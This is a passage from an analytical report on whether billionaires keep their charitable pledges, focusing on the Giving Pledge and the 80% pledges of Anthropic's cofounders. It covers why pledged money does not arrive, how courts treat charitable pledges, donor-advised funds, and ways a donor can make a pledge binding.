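Other critics defend the use of intermediaries. *Some Billionaires Pledged to Give Away Much of Their Wealth* (Schultz, 2025) cites a 2024 study by the Donor-Advised Fund Research Collaborative, which found that 54% of donor-advised funds granted at least half of their assets within three years. This counters the claim that money in these funds always goes unspent. However, 46% of the funds granted less than half, and the figures do not separate billionaires' accounts from the many smaller ones.

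The two sides disagree less about motive. Bella DeVaan, a co-author, told eJewishPhilanthropy that signers struggle to make their giving keep pace with their growing wealth. The study attributes most of the shortfall to that growth and does not claim that signers refuse to give. Collins has also said, according to Moneywise, that people who suddenly become billionaires need "a decade of slack" to work out what to do. By that standard, it would be unfair to criticize an Anthropic cofounder for giving too little before the mid-2030s.

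### Do signers give more than other billionaires?

The pledge could be useful even if few signers keep it, as long as they give more than they otherwise would have. Signers seem to be more generous than other billionaires. According to Graphic Online, Forbes gave its top score for giving in 2025 to 11 of the 400 richest Americans, those who had given away at least 20% of their fortunes. The 400 as a whole had given away 4.6%. At least six of the 11 had signed the pledge, although signers make up about 13% of American billionaires.

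But generous people are more likely to sign. Buffett had promised most of his fortune to charity in 2006, four years before he helped start the Giving Pledge. To separate the effect of signing from the signers' existing generosity, a researcher would have to match signers with non-signers of similar age, wealth and past giving, and then follow both groups.

No published study appears to have compared how much Giving Pledge signers and non-signers went on to give, so the pledge's effect on giving remains unknown. The closest is a University of Southampton paper by Sadeh, Tonin and Vlassopoulos, described in Philanthropy Daily, on which billionaires sign and why. It uses a sample of 472 people, 76 of whom had signed. In a summary for Brookings, the researchers reported that self-made billionaires were more likely to sign than heirs.

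### Pledges tied to a sale or a salary

Founders Pledge, a London charity, runs a smaller scheme that is less vague than the Giving Pledge. It asks entrepreneurs to sign a contract to donate part of what they personally receive when they sell their company, so it is clear what the pledged share is based on and when the money is due. By October 2024 members had pledged $10.3 billion and donated $1.4 billion.

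Most members have not sold their companies, so they do not owe anything yet. Dividing one figure by the other gives 14%, but this is not the share of promises kept. Suppose 100 founders each pledge shares worth $1 million. If ten sell and all ten pay, the scheme collects 10% of the total and no founder has broken their contract. If thirty sell and only ten pay, the scheme still collects 10%, but two-thirds of those who owed money have broken their contracts.

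The ratio of donations to pledges also falls whenever new members join, because their pledges are counted years before they can donate. Many start-ups fail, so part of the $10.3 billion will never fall due. A more useful measure would be the money paid as a share of the money owed on completed sales. The same caution applies to comparing the donations of Anthropic's cofounders with their pledges while the lockup lasts.

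Giving What We Can, founded in Oxford in 2009, asks people to give at least 10% of their income for the rest of their working lives. Most of its members earn ordinary salaries. Because the donation is due every year, a lapse shows up quickly, whereas a Giving Pledge signer may have no deadline for decades.

Even so, the organisation finds it hard to establish how many members keep giving. Its evaluations rely largely on donations that members record themselves, and some members stop recording but may still be giving. The share who still record gifts should therefore be read as a rough minimum for the share who keep the pledge. It is also weak evidence about founders, because giving away 80% of a fortune depends on a few very large decisions rather than a habit of giving a tenth of a salary each year.

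### Base rates for a forecaster

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in similar past cases. Forecasters start with it before considering the details of a new case. The Giving Pledge's record gives different base rates for different questions.

| Question | Result so far | Fair range |
|---|---|---|
| Will a signer have given at least half, counting their will? | 8 of 22 (36%) | 20–60% |
| Will a living signer have given half after 15 years? | 1 of 32 (3%) | 0–19% |
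| What share will a group of signers have given after 15 years? | 18% of combined wealth | 12–18% |

The first range is wide mainly because it is based on only 22 people. Eight successes out of 22 is 36%, but chance alone could produce that result if the true rate were anywhere from about 20% to 57%. Unsettled estates and the double-counted bequests suggest that the real figure is somewhat above 36%, so 40% is a reasonable starting point.

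The low end of the range in the second row uses Forbes's count, by which even the Arnolds fall short. The high end assumes that all seven donors whose giving took them off the billionaires' list had given away half their wealth.

The range in the third row depends on whether the count includes the pledge's own founders, who were unusually committed to it. The range describes the group's pooled money and is a poor guide to any one person, because individual shares run from under 1% to 62%. It also counts gifts to the donors' own foundations, so the share that had reached working charities would be lower.

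All three rates are for pledges to give half, whereas the Anthropic cofounders have pledged 80%. Feeney gave at least that share, but Hilton gave 77% and would have fallen short. The rate for an 80% pledge must therefore be lower, although eight kept pledges are too few to show how much lower.

Differences in age also make the comparison harder. Many of the signers who have died were already old when they signed, and some had been giving for decades. The Anthropic cofounders are mostly in their thirties and forties, so it may be the second half of the century before their estates show whether they kept their pledges. The fifteen-year test comes sooner, in 2041 for a pledge made public in January 2026.

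## Why promised money does not arrive

Seven causes recur in the documented cases of donors giving less than they pledged, and each tends to leave a public sign before the shortfall.

| Cause | How it holds the money back | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Growth outruns giving | The fortune grows faster than the donor gives it away | Yearly gifts stay below the break-even rate worked out below |
| The shares collapse | The promised stock loses most of its value | One stock backs the whole fund, or the fund promises grants from money it does not yet hold |
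| The donor changes his mind | He withdraws, redefines the promise or drops a recipient | A pledge letter disappears, or he starts to count business ventures as philanthropy |
| Control of the company | Giving away shares means giving up votes | The founder caps yearly gifts or asks for non-voting stock |
| Delay | No date ever makes the gift late | The donor gives little and points to his will |
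| Divorce and heirs | People who made no promise end up with the money or the decision | A spouse has not signed, or the plan relies on ageing children |
| Too much money to place | The donor cannot find enough recipients he wants to fund | Grant budgets go unspent |

### Growth outruns giving

A donor can give steadily for decades and still get richer. One line of arithmetic shows how:

next year's fortune = this year's fortune × (1 + growth) × (1 − share given)

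Suppose a founder has $10 billion in shares that gain 15% a year, and gives away 5% of them at the end of each year. The fortune still grows by 9.25% a year, because 1.15 × 0.95 = 1.0925. After 15 years the founder has given away about $17 billion and still has about $38 billion. The gifts exceed the original fortune but make up only 31% of the two amounts combined.

The fortune stops growing when the two brackets multiply to exactly 1. Solving for the share given produces the break-even rate:

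break-even rate = growth ÷ (1 + growth)

A founder whose wealth grows 15% a year must give away 13% of it each year to stop getting richer. At 5% growth the rate is 4.8%, close to the legal minimum payout for a private foundation. But a founder can keep a pledge to give away half while still getting richer. At 15% growth, a founder who gives 8.5% a year will have given away as much as they still hold after 15 years. An 80% pledge takes about 16.5% a year over the same period.

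Warren Buffett published figures on his own giving in a 2024 statement from Berkshire Hathaway, the company he then ran. In 2006 he owned 474,998 Class A shares, worth about $43 billion. Over the next 18 years he gave five foundations stock worth about $55 billion when they received it, and he still had $127 billion. The share price rose by about 11% a year, so he would have had to give away about 10% of his shares each year to keep his fortune from growing, and he gave away about 4.5%.

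By the dollar method that Collins and colleagues use, those gifts come to 30% of his wealth, although he had given away 56% of his shares. The dollar figure is lower because it values each gift at the share price on the day he made it, and he made the early gifts when the stock was cheap. The founder in the example above has likewise given away 54% of the original shares. In a rising market, a pledge counted in shares is much easier to keep than one counted in dollars.

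Growth is also the best argument for waiting. If the same founder gave nothing for 15 years and then gave everything, charities would receive $81 billion, but only if the promise lasted that long. If there were a 13% chance each year that something would end it, the expected gift would not grow at all.

### The shares collapse

The FTX Future Fund lasted less than nine months. Sam Bankman-Fried and three colleagues at his cryptocurrency businesses paid for it, and it supported work on AI safety, pandemics and other long-term risks. When it launched in February 2022, it planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought it could in principle manage $1 billion.

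The Future Fund moved quickly. After four months it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022). By September 1 the fund had awarded $160 million, Fortune (2022) reported. That was well above the minimum the fund had set itself and 16% of its upper figure.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants, according to a summary by the American Bankruptcy Institute. The $160 million is the amount awarded, and there appears to be no public figure for how much of it grantees had received before the bankruptcy. A related Bankman-Fried fund, which had promised the news organisation ProPublica money in yearly instalments, put those due in April 2023 and April 2024 on hold.

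Charities that had already received their money risked having to give it back. US bankruptcy law can let an estate recover money that an insolvent company gave away in the two years before it filed, even if the recipient knew nothing of any wrongdoing. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* described some grantees who had no funding and others who feared having to repay what they had. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023. Late that year, Effective Ventures, which housed several effective altruist charities, agreed to return about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. A total for all grantees does not seem to be public.

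Few outsiders suspected fraud, but a weakness in the fund's finances was visible from the start. It never disclosed an endowment, and its grants depended on later transfers from people whose wealth was tied to one group of companies. A grantee with a three-year award therefore needed FTX to last three years.

Shares can collapse without fraud, even after the donor has given them away. David Packard, a cofounder of the computer maker Hewlett-Packard, set up the David and Lucile Packard Foundation with his wife. The foundation held most of its money in shares of Hewlett-Packard and its spin-off, Agilent. When technology shares crashed, its assets fell from roughly $13 billion at the end of 1999 to less than $5 billion three years later, and it cut its grants and staff. A legally binding pledge would not have prevented the loss, because the foundation already owned the shares.

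### The donor changes his mind

Larry Ellison, the cofounder of the software company Oracle, promised in 2010 to give away 95% of his wealth. In July 2025 he announced that he was amending that commitment (Fortune, 2025). He wrote on X that he still believed in giving to nonprofits. But he now wanted to fund his own research institute at Oxford and for-profit ventures that the Giving Pledge does not cover (Shibu, 2026, *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as ‘Billionaire Backlash’ Grows*).

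Ellison's fortune was about $393 billion that September, so 95% of it came to $373 billion. He has not withdrawn the promise, but once for-profit ventures count towards it, almost any use of the money could qualify. In December 2025 he backed his son's Paramount deal with $40 billion. Lutz (2025), in *Larry Ellison's $40 billion pledge to his son's Paramount deal*, presents this as part of a shift towards "philanthropic capitalism". The deal is hard to see as philanthropic, since Ellison is investing in a media company that his family runs and can expect to profit if it does well.

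Other signers leave quietly. In 2024, the letter from Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, disappeared from the Giving Pledge's website without a public explanation.

Peter Thiel says he has privately urged about a dozen signers to withdraw, and that most of those he has spoken to regret signing. According to the headline of Angelo's article, Thiel's campaign is working, but the article names nobody who left because of him. He also argued to Elon Musk, mistakenly, that Bill Gates would choose where the money went. Signers choose their own recipients. Thiel says Musk answered, "What am I supposed to do—give it to my children?" (Coacci, 2025, *Peter Thiel says he warned Elon Musk to ditch donating*).

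More than a hundred people signed the Giving Pledge in its first five years, but only a few dozen have signed in the past five. Shibu notes that the reason is unclear. If the pledge works through peer pressure, fewer new signers will mean less pressure on existing ones.

A donor can also keep giving but drop the charity that was counting on the money. In 2006 Buffett made what he called an "irrevocable" lifetime commitment to the Gates Foundation. One condition was that Gates or Melinda French Gates remain alive and active in the foundation. In 2024 he said all the conditions were still being met. By then he had decided to leave the foundation nothing in his will, and in July 2026 he also stopped his yearly gifts, after donating $48 billion. The previous year's gift was worth $4.6 billion.

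Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After donating $48 billion to the Gates Foundation*, traces Warren Buffett's break with the foundation to the Gateses' divorce and later to Gates's alleged ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The foundation had five years of warning, as Buffett resigned as a trustee in 2021, changed his will in 2024 and paused his gift in June 2026 to await a law firm's review. He still gave his money to charity, about $6 billion of it that July, but to four foundations connected to his family. The Gates Foundation lost its largest outside donor even though Buffett had, by most measures, not broken a wealth pledge.

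### Keeping control of the company

A founder who gives away enough voting shares may eventually lose control of the company. In December 2015, Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan promised to give away 99% of their Facebook shares, then worth about $45 billion. Facebook told regulators at the same time that Zuckerberg would sell or give away no more than $1 billion of his shares a year for the next three years, and that he intended to keep his majority of the votes. At $1 billion a year and a constant share price, the promise would have taken about 45 years to fulfil.

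Facebook proposed issuing non-voting shares, which would have let Mark Zuckerberg give away his wealth faster without losing control of the company. Investors sued, and Facebook dropped the plan in 2017.

Buffett limited the votes he passed on with his shares by converting Class A shares into Class B before each gift. Class B shares carry far fewer votes for their value. In July 2026, for example, he converted 8,000 A shares into 12 million B shares, at the rate of 1,500 B shares per A share. A B share has one ten-thousandth of an A share's vote, so the foundations received the full value of the A shares with 15% of their votes. By then he had parted with 60% of the shares he held in 2006.

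### Delay, divorce and heirs

Buffett did not set a deadline for his giving until he was 95. In his July 2026 statement, which Berkshire Hathaway published, he promised to give all his remaining shares to the four family foundations by December 31, 2034. He explained that his children "are unfortunately growing older".

Buffett died on December 1, 2026, less than five months later. Gerut's *The Oracle of Omaha, Warren Buffett, passes away at 96* (2026) reports that he left an estimated $160 billion, the vast majority of it to a new charitable trust. If the trust receives that money, he will have given away well over half his wealth, but his heirs will have to distribute most of it. In July, IBTimes UK's *Warren Buffett Races to Give Away $140B Fortune by 2034* (2026) put the necessary pace at $17 billion a year or more. Giving away $160 billion over the eight remaining years would take $20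 billion a year, or nearly $25 billion if the shares gain 5% annually. America's wealthiest donors together gave $22.4 billion in 2025, according to figures Angelo cites.

Heirs can slow giving if they want the money themselves or disagree about how to use it, but they can also speed it up. *Philanthropy leader at Warren Buffett and Bill Gates’ Giving Pledge* (Fore, 2026) reports that many heirs are pressing their parents to give sooner. That account comes from within philanthropy, where heirs who are uninterested in giving are less likely to be involved.

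Divorce can transfer part of a fortune to someone who never promised to give it away, but it can also move money to the spouse who gives more. MacKenzie Scott received a large block of Amazon shares when she divorced Jeff Bezos in 2019, and she signed the Giving Pledge that year, which Bezos has never done. Scott has since given away $26 billion. Her gifts in 2025 alone, $7.2 billion, exceeded Forbes's estimate of what Bezos had given in his lifetime.

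### Too much money to place

Buffett wrote in a letter to shareholders that he had once considered "various grand philanthropic plans" of his own and that they "did not prove feasible". Angelo reads this as doubt about the Giving Pledge, but Buffett still called the pledge a success in March 2026.

The Future Fund's update shows the difficulty in more detail. The fund had a large budget, a deadline and staff who wanted to spend quickly. More than 1,700 people and groups applied to its open call, and it funded 69 of them, or 4%. It also gave more than 100 outsiders budgets for making grants. Over half of them had made no grants by mid-June, about ten weeks after the programme expanded, although others had spent their full budgets and received more.

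Small grants limited how much money moved. The 119 smallest, each under $50,000, totaled about $2 million, while 41 grants of $500,000 or more totaled $109 million. The average grant was about $500,000. At that size, a donor would need more than 220,000 grants to give away $112 billion, the value of the Anthropic cofounders' pledge at the offer price.

Scott's giving shows that the difficulty of placing a fortune is partly a result of the donor's choices. She gave $7.2 billion to more than 120 organisations, an average of at most $60 million each. Giving away $112 billion in gifts of that size would take about 1,900 gifts. Large established charities can absorb such sums, but a young field with few organisations often can't. The difficulty therefore depends mostly on how narrow the donor's interests are.

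### How AI founders differ

The risk of a **collapse in the shares** is greater for AI founders than for most earlier donors. Anthropic's cofounders hold nearly all their known wealth in one newly listed company. Its staff's pledges, its matching shares and its charitable fund consist of the same stock. TechCrunch valued those three sources at $156 billion on the first day of trading, and Canelakes calculated that they were worth $12 billion less two trading days later. A fall as deep as the Packard Foundation's would cut the cofounders' pledge from $112 billion to about $41 billion. Having ten Anthropic donors instead of one would not reduce a charity's exposure to such a fall. Anthropic's audited accounts make a fraud like FTX's less likely, but they do not protect against a market crash.

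Growth is less of an obstacle for Anthropic's cofounders if they count their pledge in shares, as the company's filing does, because the number of shares they owe stays the same at any price. If they counted it in dollars, none of them could have given fast enough to keep up with growth in 2026. Forbes put each cofounder's fortune at $3.7 billion in January (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*), and each holding was worth about $20 billion at the November offer price. To keep their fortune at the January level, a cofounder would have had to give away about 81% of the shares in ten months, roughly the whole pledge. The January estimate relied on an old valuation, so part of that rise had already happened by then. Musk and Sam Altman promised a share of their wealth, so they face the full effect of growth.

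**Control** is also a weaker reason to keep stock at Anthropic, where the cofounders' special share lets them keep their influence after giving most of their stock away. It is a stronger reason for Musk, who said in January 2024 that he was uncomfortable building up Tesla's AI work without about 25% of the company's votes. Large gifts of voting stock would take him further from that target.

It is harder to judge whether the cofounders will change their minds. Dario Amodei has publicly criticised wealthy people in technology for a "cynical and nihilistic attitude" to philanthropy, so a reversal would embarrass him more than most. But any founder could follow Ellison if they came to believe that their own ventures do more good than a charity could. People who started an AI company because they thought it would make AI safer may find that argument especially persuasive.

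AI company founders will probably find it harder to place their money than Buffett or Scott did if they favour AI safety and similar small fields, because thousands of Anthropic employees may be looking for recipients in those fields at the same time.

Delay is the larger danger. The cofounders are young, and over the decades ahead a divorce, a quarrel or a change of mind could keep them from giving. Delay would also make the money less useful, by Amodei's own reasoning. He expects AI eventually to be able to do everything, and he presents the measures he proposes, including philanthropy, as ways to get people through the transition. A bequest in 2070 would probably come too late to help them do that.

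## Ways to bind a pledge and get the money spent

A founder who fears having a change of mind about a pledge can make it harder to back out. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman, a socialist, who will inherit vast estates and wants the peasants to have them. He suspects that wealth will change his views, so he signs a contract that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. The Prindle Institute (2022), an ethics centre at DePauw University, contrasts this contract with an ordinary personal pledge, which people can drop as easily as they make it.

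Donors have five main ways to bind themselves, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Device | What it secures | What it costs the donor | How the donor can evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Embarrassment for a donor who backs out | Almost nothing | Redefine the promise, or keep waiting |
| Published yearly accounts | A record that outsiders can check | Privacy | Count transfers to their own fund as finished gifts, or stop publishing |
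| Signed contract with a named charity | A debt the charity can sue for | Freedom to change their mind | Choose a friendly charity that will not sue |
| Irrevocable transfer | The shares leave the donor's ownership | The wealth itself | Leave the money unspent in a fund they advise or run |
| Closing date for the fund | A last day for spending | A lasting institution | Persuade the trustees to postpone it |

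Each Anthropic cofounder could, with little effort, publish a yearly account of the number of shares promised, the number transferred, the vehicles that received them and the amount those vehicles had granted to working charities. Counting shares instead of dollars would keep changes in the share price from obscuring progress, and the grant total would show whether money had moved beyond the founder's own fund. But because publication would be voluntary, a founder could stop as soon as the figures became embarrassing.

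### When courts enforce a promise to a charity

American courts mostly judge charitable pledges by contract law, which does not normally enforce a promise to make a gift. For a promise to be binding, the person making it must get something in return, which lawyers call consideration. *Charitable Pledges* (Drennan, 2015) describes an aunt who signed a $3,000 note for her eight-year-old nephew because he was "a nice boy". In 1919 Judge Benjamin Cardozo of New York's highest court held that her estate owed the nephew nothing, because he had given nothing in exchange.

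Eight years later, Cardozo found a way to enforce a promised gift to a college. In June 1921, Mary Yates Johnston promised Allegheny College in Pennsylvania $5,000, payable 30 days after her death. On the back of the form, she asked that the gift carry her name and pay for the education of students preparing for the ministry. She paid $1,000 in December 1923 but withdrew the promise the following July. After she died, the college sued her executor, a bank, for the remaining $4,000.

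Cardozo (1927) ruled for the college in *Allegheny College v. National Chautauqua County Bank of Jamestown*. He reasoned that by accepting the $1,000, the college had taken on a duty to keep Johnston's name attached to the fund and to mention it when announcing the scholarship. That duty, however small, was what she received in return for her promise. Two of the seven judges disagreed. Judge Kellogg wrote that Johnston had called the money a gift and had not asked the college to do anything in return, so the majority was straining to turn a gift into a trade.

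A charity can also win by showing reliance, meaning that it spent money or took on obligations because it expected the gift. Cardozo noted that New York already accepted reliance as a substitute for consideration in charity cases, although he did not need it to decide this one. In 1981 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many judges, revised its summary of contract law to treat a charitable pledge as binding even without proof of reliance.

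Most states have not followed. Abely (2022) found in *The Uncertain Role of Reliance in the Enforcement of Charitable Subscriptions* that only courts in Iowa and New Jersey had clearly dropped the reliance requirement, while Maryland's highest court had declined to. The ACTEC Foundation's *An Introduction to Charitable Pledges* gives a different list of states that enforce pledges without consideration or reliance: Alabama, Indiana and New Jersey. It adds that Pennsylvania enforces a pledge in which the donor states an intention to be bound.

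California law matters most for Anthropic's founders, since the company is based there. The state's courts enforce a pledge only if there was consideration or reliance, according to *Enforceability of Charitable Pledges* (Park, 2015). A charity can provide consideration by promising to name a building or scholarship after the donor. It can show reliance by starting construction, if the donor knew or should have known that it would. A 2009 proposal to make every written pledge enforceable in California never became law.

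These differences matter less in practice, because judges want charities to win. Drennan concludes that most US courts would enforce a signed pledge to a named charity once the donor had made the first payment. They would do so even if the donor stopped paying after learning that the charity's officials had billed it for their extravagant lifestyles. He also found that about 95% of standard pledge forms do not make clear whether the donor is legally bound.

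Drennan thinks this misleads donors, and wants courts to enforce a pledge only under ordinary contract rules or on clear evidence that the donor meant to be bound. Abely would make pledges easier to enforce, to encourage private giving. A founder who signed an explicitly binding contract would probably have to pay under either proposal.

A charity may decide not to sue even when it has a good case. In 2016 Duke University filed a claim against the estate of the energy executive Aubrey McClendon for the unpaid part of an $18.75 million pledge, but withdrew it within a week. Suing a donor's family can discourage other donors, which may cost a university more than it could recover.

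### Pledges to no one in particular

The rules above help a charity only if someone has promised it something. When a founder pledges money to "philanthropic causes", no charity has agreed to do anything in return, and none can show that it reasonably spent money because of a promise that never mentioned it. Even a sympathetic court would not know which of a million American charities to pay, or how much. Abely also notes that a "mere statement of intent" does not count as a promise.

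Nobody else is likely to sue in a charity's place. State attorneys general oversee charities, but Drennan reports that they do not sue donors to enforce pledges. Signers of the Giving Pledge can't sue one another, because the organisers described it as a moral commitment. The lawyer David Scott Sloan, quoted in Holland & Knight's *Some Billionaires Not Meeting Giving Pledge Promises* (2015), thinks they chose the word "moral" deliberately. Wealthy donors know how a moral commitment differs from a legal one, because they often sign binding contracts to pay a charity over several years.

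A pledge made for publicity may be unenforceable even when it names a recipient. A Louisiana court refused to enforce a pledge from a longshoremen's union to Dillard University because it considered the pledge a publicity "gimmick" that neither side had understood as a real agreement.

The Anthropic cofounders' revocable pledge is even weaker because it names no recipient. A charity that hired staff expecting the money would almost certainly have no claim if it never came.

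A contract with a named charity solves this problem, and entrepreneurs who join Founders Pledge already sign one. But the contract also creates a debt, as the ACTEC Foundation explains, so the donor's estate may have to pay it. The donor gets no tax deduction until the charity receives the money. If the donor's private foundation pays the debt instead, the tax authorities can treat the payment as self-dealing, because it relieves the donor of a personal obligation.

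The contract's strength also depends on whether the charity is willing to enforce it. If a founder promises 100 million shares to a foundation they chair, the founder leads the board that has the right to sue.

### Giving up the shares

Once a donor has irrevocably transferred the shares, there is no promise left for a court to enforce. In 1984 Chuck Feeney, who cofounded the airport retailer Duty Free Shoppers, signed over his 38.75% stake to a foundation he had set up in Bermuda. It was the first of a group later called the Atlantic Philanthropies, and he kept less than $5 million for himself. An American foundation could not have held so large a stake for long because of the 20% limit on voting stock. By using Bermuda, Feeney avoided that limit and American disclosure rules, but gave up the tax deduction.

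Feeney still helped decide where the money went, but he could not take it back. When the luxury goods group LVMH bought control of the retailer in the late 1990s, about $1.6 billion went to his foundations instead of to him. The sale also ended 13 years of secrecy about the gift. He signed the Giving Pledge in 2011, 27 years after he gave up ownership of the fortune. According to Collins and colleagues, Bill Gates recalled that Feeney advised him to ask donors for more than half of their wealth, and for as much as possible during their lifetimes.

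Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, early investors in Anthropic, gave up their shares in 2025, before the company went public. A spokesperson told The New York Times that they moved the stake to a nonprofit to avoid profiting from it personally, Pollard reported. They had a particular reason to do this because they also fund Coefficient Giving, which has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes that include AI safety, and that work could affect the value of their investment.

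The transfer removed their personal gain but left a conflict of interest, since the nonprofit has more to give away if Anthropic's shares rise. They have not named the nonprofit, so outsiders can't look up its tax return to see how much of the money it has granted.

Another limitation of Feeney's gift was that it had no spending deadline. Atlantic had existed for 20 years when its board decided in 2002 to spend everything and close.

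### Money waiting in donor-advised funds

Donor-advised funds have no required payout, but as a group they look active. In 2023 they granted 23.9% of the assets they had held at the start of the year, nearly five times the minimum rate for private foundations.

Readers can learn little about individual accounts from that figure. Suppose a charity hosts 100 accounts of $1 million each, and in one year 20 of them grant everything and the other 80 grant nothing. The charity reports a payout rate of 20%, although the typical account paid out nothing.

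New contributions can also make it look as though older money is being granted. The national rate divides the year's grants by the assets held in January, so it counts grants made from money that arrived later. Suppose a charity starts the year with a single account of $100 million, which makes no grants. In March a second donor puts in $20 million, and the charity grants all of it by June. The reported payout rate is again 20%, even though the charity has granted none of the money it held in January. Adding new contributions to the denominator lowers the rate to 17%, but still doesn't show that the first account granted nothing.

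Data on individual accounts are therefore more useful. The Council of Michigan Foundations found that more than a third of the accounts at the state's community foundations granted nothing in 2020. A year without grants does not prove hoarding, and in the three-year study that Schultz cites, just over half of the funds had granted at least half of their assets. Neither finding helps much in predicting what an AI founder with a billion-dollar account would do.

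Supporters of a required payout argue that the public loses tax revenue as soon as a donor funds an account but may wait decades for any benefit. Collins and colleagues want Congress to ensure that the money reaches working charities. In 2021 Senators Angus King and Chuck Grassley proposed a bill requiring donors who wanted an immediate income tax deduction to distribute the money within 15 years. Donors who wanted more time would have received the deduction only when the money reached charities. Congress did not pass the bill.

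Opponents reply that donor-advised funds already pay out faster than foundations, and that donors could treat a legal minimum as a target, as many foundations do with their 5% minimum. Some donors also have a good reason to save, such as building up enough for a large gift or funding their giving in retirement.

The first of these objections relies on the same averages that hide idle accounts. A 5% rule for each host charity would change almost nothing, because the charity in the first example would pass easily with 80 idle accounts. A rule for each account would have more effect, but would also apply to small savers. The King–Grassley deadline avoids part of this problem because it allows several years without grants as long as the money eventually goes out. It would work only if moving money from one donor-advised fund to another did not count as paying it out.

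### Foundations that plan to close

A private foundation that spends only the legal minimum can last forever, but one that sets a closing date must also spend its capital. The table compares three foundations that start with $10 billion and earn 6% a year. The first grants 5% of its assets at the end of each year, and the other two pay out equal annual amounts until they run out of money.

| | First-year grants | Total after 10 years | Total after 20 years | Left after 20 years |
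|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetual, 5% a year | $530m | $5.5bn | $11.3bn | $11.5bn |
| Closes after 20 years | $872m | $8.7bn | $17.4bn | Nothing |
| Closes after 10 years | $1.36bn | $13.6bn | $13.6bn | Nothing |

Ignoring inflation, the perpetual foundation's total grants overtake the 20-year foundation's in year 30. Someone who cares equally about every decade might therefore prefer the perpetual foundation, but someone who thinks the next decade matters most would choose the one that closes after ten years, which grants two and a half times as much as the perpetual one in that period.

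A foundation can also shrink without a formal closing date. If it earned 6% a year and paid out 9.2%, the median rate for foundations of the original Giving Pledge signers who are still living, it would lose half its assets in about 18 years.

Atlantic made its last grants in 2016 and closed in 2020, meeting the deadline its board had set 18 years earlier. It gave away about $8 billion in all. Some foundations close so that later trustees cannot use the money for purposes the donor did not intend, as the John M. Olin Foundation did in 2005.

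Bill Gates has set a closing date for a much larger foundation. He had planned for the Gates Foundation to close 20 years after his death, but in May 2025 he moved the date to December 31, 2045. He expected it to spend more than $200 billion by then, about twice what it had spent in its first 25 years. Much of that money depends on gifts Gates has yet to make, and the foundation has since lost Warren Buffett's yearly contributions.

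A board can easily postpone a closing date that is only its own policy. The donor can make the date firmer by writing it into the terms of the gift. Buffett set a similar condition when he began giving to the Gates Foundation in 2006. After a short start-up period, the foundation had to spend the value of each yearly gift on top of 5% of its other assets, so it could not simply add his money to its endowment.

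Closing has drawbacks too. Grantees lose a funder, and staff may leave before the work is done. The foundation also has to find good uses for much more money each year, which is hard in a small field.

### Whether to give now or later

The case for waiting is that invested money grows and donors learn. A founder who has spent ten years building a company may know little about malaria or school reform, and the charity best able to use the money may not exist yet. Against that, the founder may never give, and problems may get worse or become harder to influence in the meantime. These considerations fit into one formula for the value of giving a dollar next year instead of today:

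value of waiting = (1 + growth) × (1 − chance the gift never happens) × (1 − yearly fall in what a dollar achieves)

Waiting is better if the result is above 1. Suppose investments grow by 7% a year and the donor has a 3% chance of backing out. If a dollar achieves 2% less each year, the result is 1.017, so waiting is slightly better. If it achieves 10% less, the result is 0.93, so giving now is better.

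The last term varies by cause. It is large for an epidemic that money could stop this year, and may be close to zero for a university that expects to be teaching in 2100. The term also depends on what other donors do. If a charity expects $1 million this year and $10 million next year, an extra $100,000 raises this year's budget by 10% but next year's by only 1%. Jeff Kaufman's case for giving before the Anthropic money arrives rests on this arithmetic, which also suggests that the Anthropic donors should not all give to the same charities in 2027.

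People who expect AI to transform society soon think the last term is very large. Money for research on AI safety or for better AI laws may do a great deal before the most powerful systems arrive and very little afterwards. If AI then makes the world much richer, a dollar may also relieve less hardship than it does today. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that the sense of "extreme peril" and promise around AI should make AI donors act more urgently than earlier donors did. He also noted that few technology executives have managed to give away their fortunes. Adam Nash, chief executive of the donor-advised fund provider Daffy, expects younger donors to give faster, but his company benefits when they open accounts, and money in an account has not yet been granted to a charity.

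The same forecast can also support waiting. If AI transforms the economy, shares in AI companies may rise enormously, and better AI tools may let charities do more with each dollar. If Anthropic's shares tripled in five years, waiting would be a mistake only if each dollar given at the end did less than a third as much good as a dollar given now. For safety research, that seems plausible to anyone who expects the decisive period within those five years. For someone who expects it in the 2040s, money given now could go to weak projects and leave little for that period.

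Donors don't have to settle this question before giving up their shares. A charity can hold shares while it looks for good projects, and it can usually sell them without paying capital gains tax. Growth and learning are therefore reasons to delay grants, but much weaker reasons to delay the transfer. Transferring the shares early almost eliminates the chance that the donor will back out, and the money can still grow.

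### Proposals to bind the Anthropic cofounders

Some effective altruists have proposed asking or pressing the Anthropic cofounders to make their pledges legally binding. They point to the Giving Pledge's record and argue that even sincere people often fail to follow through. Another proposal is that donors update their wills as soon as they pledge. That would protect charities if a founder died unexpectedly, but the founder could later change the will again. Many Anthropic employees have gone further by moving shares irrevocably into donor-advised funds.

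A contract could cover only the number of shares and the date, leaving the recipients to be chosen later. This is one response to the objection that a founder's finances and intentions may be too complicated to fix in a contract. There is good reason not to choose every recipient now, because the cofounders have not chosen their causes and a badly drafted agreement could commit billions to a charity that later became ineffective.

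A contract could require a cofounder with 240 million shares to transfer 192 million of them to charities by the end of 2035, with any shortfall going to one named charity. The founder could choose other recipients until then, but the named charity would have a reason to sue for any shares not transferred. To enforce the pledge under California law, the charity would need to give something in return, such as naming a programme after the founder, or show that it had relied on the promise. It should also be independent of the founder, or it might never sue. The contract would have to exclude transfers to philanthropic LLCs, and could count a gift to a donor-advised fund only once the fund had granted the money.

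Tax is another reason to give slowly. At the offer price, 192 million shares are worth about $16 billion. A founder who gave them all to a public charity in one year would need an income of nearly $9 billion a year to use the whole deduction before it expired. Spreading the gifts over more years would save more tax. But a contract can allow for instalments, and the founder avoids capital gains tax on the donated shares either way.

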